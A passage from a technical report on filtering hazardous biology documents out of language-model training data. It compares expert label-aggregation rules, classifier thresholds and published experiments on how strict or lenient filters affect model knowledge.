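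Exclusions can also make a test harder. The comparison of AI models with dermatologists could use only 78 of 318 cases, because it required reconstructing each dermatologist's diagnoses from the published labels. The dermatologists had been less confident and had agreed less on those 78 cases than on the 240 excluded ones. A developer should check whether the excluded documents differ from the ones that remain.

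A developer can keep disputed documents in the test set and report results separately by level of agreement. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) sorted its cases this way. A case was easy if all three dermatologists on a panel gave the same diagnosis, medium if two did and hard if none agreed. Hazard labels allow only two answers, so at least two of three experts always agree, and it is more useful to group documents by how many experts flagged them. The first table for the invented filter does this, and a reader who prefers another reference rule can use its four rows to calculate the filter's recall under that rule.

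Each row needs enough documents to be informative. Catching 38 of 40 unanimously flagged documents is consistent with a true rate from about 83% to 99%. A developer who mainly cares about those documents should collect more of them.

The average scores in such a table are easy to misread, because even a perfect classifier's average score for a group of documents can differ from the share of experts who flagged them. In the earlier example of three equally good experts, nearly all documents with one flag out of three are harmless ones that a single expert flagged by accident, and only 5% of experts would flag them again. A perfect classifier trained on soft labels would therefore give this group an average score of about 0.06, not 0.33. To check calibration, the developer has to group documents by their scores and then look at the votes, not the other way round.

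## What the choice of rule does to the corpus and the trained model

The label rule and the developer's removal threshold together determine which documents are removed from the corpus. If documents differ only in the share of experts who would flag them, the developer can cancel the effect of the rule by choosing a suitable threshold.

### Correcting the rule with the threshold

Suppose five experts vote on each document in the training sample, and the developer wants to remove every document that more than 20% of experts would flag. As with the 30% limit in the previous section, the classifier trained on each kind of label needs its own threshold: about 0.06 for majority labels, 0.67 for any-flag labels and 0.20 for soft labels. If all three classifiers fit their labels perfectly, they rank the documents in the same order, and these thresholds produce the same corpus.

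Some of these thresholds are much harder to find than others with a small labelled sample. The table shows roughly how many documents of each kind the experts would have to label before the difference between the two kinds' average labels is twice its standard error.

| Shares of experts who would flag the two kinds | Majority labels | Any-flag labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 104 | 27 | 20 |
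| 40% and 50% | 56 | 189 | 39 |
| 80% and 90% | 104 | 13,700 | 20 |

Majority labels are a poor choice for a cautious developer because they contain little information about documents that only a few experts would flag. If an any-flag filter removes too much science, the developer will struggle to loosen it, because any-flag labels barely distinguish documents that half of experts would flag from documents that nearly all would.

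Rounding can also erase distinctions the classifier has learned. To two decimal places, the any-flag score is 1.00 whether 70%, 80% or 90% of experts would flag a document, and the majority score is 0.00 whether 1% or 5% would. Storing the logits instead of the scores avoids this.

When some experts are much more likely than others to flag certain documents, the any-flag and majority rules can rank documents differently, and adjusting the threshold can't correct this. Suppose a virologist would flag one kind of paper with probability 0.9 and two generalists would each flag it with probability 0.05. All three would each flag a second kind with probability 0.4. A classifier trained on any-flag labels scores the first kind at 0.91 and the second at 0.78, but one trained on majority labels scores them at 0.09 and 0.35. With the majority-trained classifier, any threshold that removes the first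 kind also removes the second.

If nobody on the panel recognises a hazard, every rule labels the document 0. A lower threshold would remove it only by also removing a great deal of harmless text. Strict filtering of neighbouring subjects may not help either. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data of a 650-million-parameter protein model, the model became worse mainly at those families and stayed about as good at the rest. Language models may transfer more between subjects than protein models do, but they could well still learn a hazardous subject that the labels miss entirely.

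### Strict and lenient filters in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on how a filter's strictness affects a language model, although they varied the filter and not the experts' votes. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 500 billion tokens in the main stage and 50 billion in the final stage. The strict filter used only the term list and removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The lenient filter added the classifier in the final stage, at the threshold of 0.0105, and removed 4.96% of documents there.

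On WMDP's four-choice biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the strictly filtered model 39.9% and the leniently filtered model 41.2%. These scores overstate the models' knowledge of biology, because three other language models could answer 405 of the questions from the answer choices alone. The next table shows results from two tests. The first leaves out those 405 questions. In the second, the model rated each answer without being shown the others. Guessing would score 25% on both. The table also includes models for which the team used the classifier in the main stage.

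| Main stage | Final stage | Biology, choices shown | Biology, choices hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list | Classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier | Classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Classifier | Term list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

With each of the four filters, the model scored close to guessing on the second test. The filters differ only slightly, and their ranking changes between the two tests. The strictest filter lowered general knowledge scores by half a percentage point on average. The apparent gain from the classifier comes mostly from one test, which measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improved the models.

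Within this range, stricter filtering changed little. But even the lenient filter was strict compared with a majority vote. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage and 2.02% in the final stage. They left this model out of their main tests, although it would have been a better guide to what happens when a developer removes only the clearest cases.

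General knowledge tests can also miss losses that a biologist would notice. The lenient filter removed many ordinary biomedical papers. It also removed documents from the final stage whose loss does a model little harm. These included a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopaedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and documents unrelated to biology, such as a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

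Some false flags may come from removing a long document whenever any of its pieces scores above the threshold. This is the any-flag rule applied to pieces instead of experts. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of pieces at random, it will remove 18% of harmless documents that are 20 pieces long, so long reviews and textbooks are more likely to be wrongly removed than short web pages. A developer could require a higher score for longer documents, but this could miss a long document that is hazardous because of one short passage.

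O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They inferred from the low test scores that recall was high enough. On their test documents, the term list had 98% recall and 44% precision, or 58% precision without the web documents. Its precision on the corpus could be far lower. The list removed about 34.5 million documents from the main stage. If one in 1,000 of all the documents in that stage were hazardous, only about 400,000 of the removed documents, or 1.2%, would be hazardous.

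### What missed documents and false flags do to a model

Filtering leaves hazardous knowledge in the training data when the classifier misses documents, and removes harmless knowledge when it flags documents wrongly. Experiments that mix the two errors provide little evidence about the effects of rules that mainly produce one of them.

Rathi and Radford mixed them when they flipped their filter's decisions at random. They measured success by how much less computation an unfiltered model needs to become equally good at predicting medical text. Their best classifier, which judged single tokens, already disagreed with 11% of the reference labels. Randomly flipping a share r of its decisions gives an error rate of

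1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r,

so flipping 5% of decisions raises the error rate to 14.9%. Filtering lost effectiveness fastest when the error rate was low, and further errors then did less and less additional damage.

Rathi and Radford's experiment flipped filtering decisions at random, which returned some medical text to the training data and removed the same fraction of harmless text. The returned medical text presumably made filtering less effective. Any-flag labels err almost entirely by flagging harmless documents. In the three-expert example, they miss 0.8% of hazardous documents and wrongly flag 14% of harmless ones, while majority labels miss 10.4% and wrongly flag 0.7%. The experiment is therefore a stronger warning about the documents that majority vote misses than about the any-flag rule's false flags. It also concerns errors in the filter's final decisions, not random errors in the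 training labels, which a classifier can partly average out.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested the effect of missed documents alone. They trained models with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep the models from learning Spanish. In each successive run, they left a larger share of the Spanish stories unlabeled, so the filter missed them. Even a few missed stories made the models trained on filtered data noticeably better at Spanish.

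Their alternative, selective gradient masking, is less affected by such misses. It keeps the labelled Spanish stories in the training data but lets them change only a small reserved part of the model, which the developer sets to zero afterwards. Stories without a label can change the whole model, but the missed Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved part, so setting it to zero also removed much of what the model had learned from them.

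Models trained with this method were worse at English than models trained on filtered data. In a second test, which removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method made general learning about 6% less efficient. But it gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either a filter for biology articles or a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method offers no similar protection against false flags, because a harmless paper labelled hazardous mainly trains the part of the model that the developer deletes. It would therefore suit majority labels better than any-flag labels.

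The closest test of the any-flag rule used four classifiers on images instead of experts on documents. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators and measured the share of outputs that were unsafe, mostly in response to prompts written to provoke unsafe images. Without filtering, the share was 20.6%. Removing the 1.2% of training images that one classifier flagged lowered it to 16.6%. Removing the 14.7% that at least one of the four flagged, about twelve times as many images, lowered it to 13.6%. The extra removals did reduce unsafe outputs further, but the any-flag rule removed far more images for each percentage point of reduction.

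Stricter filtering also brought diminishing returns in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. With 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries (4.8% of the data instead of 0.11%) made the loss of performance on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as large. The extra filtering barely changed performance on other proteins, and it reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues could use taxonomy to separate viral proteins from others. Experts who disagree about hazardous documents have no such clear boundary, so removing documents they wrongly flag is likely to do more harm to performance on other material.

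Rathi and Radford found that a developer with enough computing power can tolerate low precision. They varied the threshold of their token classifier and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the remaining text. As the models grew, the more aggressive filters came closer to the goal of removing medical ability while keeping other abilities. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the target text but leaves some harmless text on every subject, and a larger model can learn more from that text. However, these filters also made the models worse at non-medical text.

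This supports the any-flag rule only if other documents left in the corpus cover the same material as the harmless ones it removes. A larger model cannot learn a laboratory's results if the filter has removed the only papers that report them.

### From 10,000 labelled documents to 100 million

The table extends the three-expert example to a corpus of 100 million documents. As before, 1% of the documents are hazardous, and the experts make independent errors, with 80% recall and a 5% false-flag rate. The trained filter is assumed to make errors on new documents at the same rates as its training labels. The table also includes two procedures from earlier sections, with the same accuracy as in those sections. In one, a fourth expert reviews documents with a single flag. In the other, a senior expert decides on documents about which two others disagree.

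| Rule for the training labels | Hazardous documents left in (of 1 million) | Harmless documents lost (of 99 million) | Hazardous share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 8,000 | 14.1 million | 1 in 10,600 |
| One flag and a second review | 27,200 | 1.39 million | 1 in 3,600 |
| Senior expert settles disputes | 56,000 | 0.34 million | 1 in 1,800 |
| Majority of three | 104,000 | 0.72 million | 1 in 950 |
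| Unanimity | 488,000 | 0.01 million | 1 in 200 |

The table has no row for soft labels because their result depends on the threshold. If the classifier reproduces each document's vote share, a threshold of 0.2 gives the any-flag result and 0.5 gives the majority result.

Compared with majority vote, the any-flag rule removes 96,000 more hazardous documents and 13.4 million more harmless ones. Following the senior expert removes more hazardous documents and fewer harmless ones than majority vote, if she is as accurate as assumed. If only one document in 1,000 were hazardous, the any-flag filter would leave in 800 hazardous documents and the majority filter 10,400, but the number of harmless documents lost would hardly change.

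It is uncertain whether the number of hazardous documents or their share of the corpus matters more. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, the same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2% unsafe outputs in a training set of one million and 20.6% in a set of eight million, so the share mattered. The share may matter less for knowledge, since a rare laboratory method might appear in only a few documents. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that even a small absolute number of malicious documents can influence a large model. In the table, the rules rank in the same order by either measure.

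The most important assumption is that the filter has the same error rates as its labels. If the experts' errors are random, and the classifier can otherwise tell hazardous documents from harmless ones, it will average the errors out. It would score harmless documents near 0.14 and hazardous ones near 0.99 under the any-flag rule, and near 0.01 and 0.90 under majority vote. A threshold of 0.5 would sort the documents correctly in both cases, so the choice of rule would make no difference.

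Systematic errors in labels can survive training. For example, Rathi and Radford's stronger document classifier did no better than the weak one that had labelled its training data, although their token classifier did improve. An aggregation rule can also produce systematic errors, for instance when most of the panel has never worked with a particular technique.

The developer therefore needs to know which errors follow a pattern. If generalists always miss a certain technique but their false flags are random, a majority filter leaves that technique in the corpus, while an any-flag filter removes little harmless text. If the misses are random but one expert consistently flags vaccine papers, the any-flag filter removes those papers with almost no benefit.

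Developers can check for such patterns before filtering. They can train a classifier on part of the labelled sample to predict which documents have exactly one flag, then test it on the rest. If it does no better than chance, the lone flags may be random, or the sample may be too small to show a pattern. If it does much better, a filter trained on any-flag labels will probably remove similar documents throughout the corpus. Someone who knows the subject should then read some of the documents with lone flags to find out whether the flags were right.

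A small loss overall can also be a large loss in a narrow field. Majority vote removes 0.72 million harmless documents, less than 1% of those in the corpus. If they all came from a field with two million harmless documents, the model would miss more than a third of that field's harmless documents. A developer should count removals by subject as well as overall.

### Alternatives to removing disputed documents

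If the filter reproduces the experts' voting patterns, about 13.5 million documents in the corpus resemble those that exactly one of three experts flagged. Only about 96,000 of them are hazardous. Experts cannot read all 13.5 million, because at five minutes each that would take more than a million hours.

A large language model could do the second review instead, but the computation required is significant for a small developer. O'Brien and colleagues used about 4.45 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations to label roughly 75,000 web documents with Llama 3.3 70B. At that rate, reviewing 13.5 million documents would take about 8 × 10²¹ operations, a quarter of what they used to train one of their models. The fraction would be far smaller for a developer training a much larger model. The reviewing model would also need testing on real disputed documents, because a similar second step did not improve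 Chen and colleagues' filter.

Developers could also remove only the dangerous passages. The review article that two of five experts flagged could lose its section on laboratory methods and keep its account of how the viruses pass between animals. Rathi and Radford tested two methods, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces the flagged tokens, so the model never sees them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did. With their largest models, retraining to restore medical ability took about twice as much text after loss masking as after document filtering, and almost nine times as much after removal.

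Experts may not have to mark individual passages. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers by giving every token its document's label, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. But medicine is probably an easy case because many medical words are recognisable on their own, whereas a hazardous method may use ordinary laboratory terms. Token filtering also cannot help much when an article is hazardous because it gathers scattered steps in one place, since each passage may be harmless on its own.

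Developers who do remove disputed documents can replace them with harmless text on the same subjects. O'Brien and colleagues did this with their lenient filter. In the final stage, they filled the gaps with documents that contained listed terms but that the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. The resulting model had the highest general knowledge score of the five in the table, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the replacements from that of the lenient filter. For hazard labels, developers could choose replacements from documents that resemble those no expert flagged. These would preserve general knowledge of a field, but not the specific findings of the removed papers.

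For selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues divide training text into a target group, a group to keep and an unlabelled group for uncertain cases. A developer could put documents that all experts flagged in the first group, documents that nobody flagged in the second and disputed ones in the third, where training on them can change the whole model. The harmless documents in the third group would still add to the model's general knowledge, while some of what it learned from the hazardous ones would end up in the part of the model that the developer deletes. Shilov and colleagues did not test this with divided expert votes.

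Some methods make false flags more harmful. Glarou and Jaggi combine filtering with suppression, in which training pushes the model away from the target text. If a harmless paper enters the suppression set by mistake, the model misses its content and also learns to be worse at it. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the accuracy of their classifier, so the size of this effect is unknown. They point out that the best texts to suppress need not be the ones to remove. A developer could therefore suppress only the documents that every expert flagged, and do no more than remove the disputed ones.
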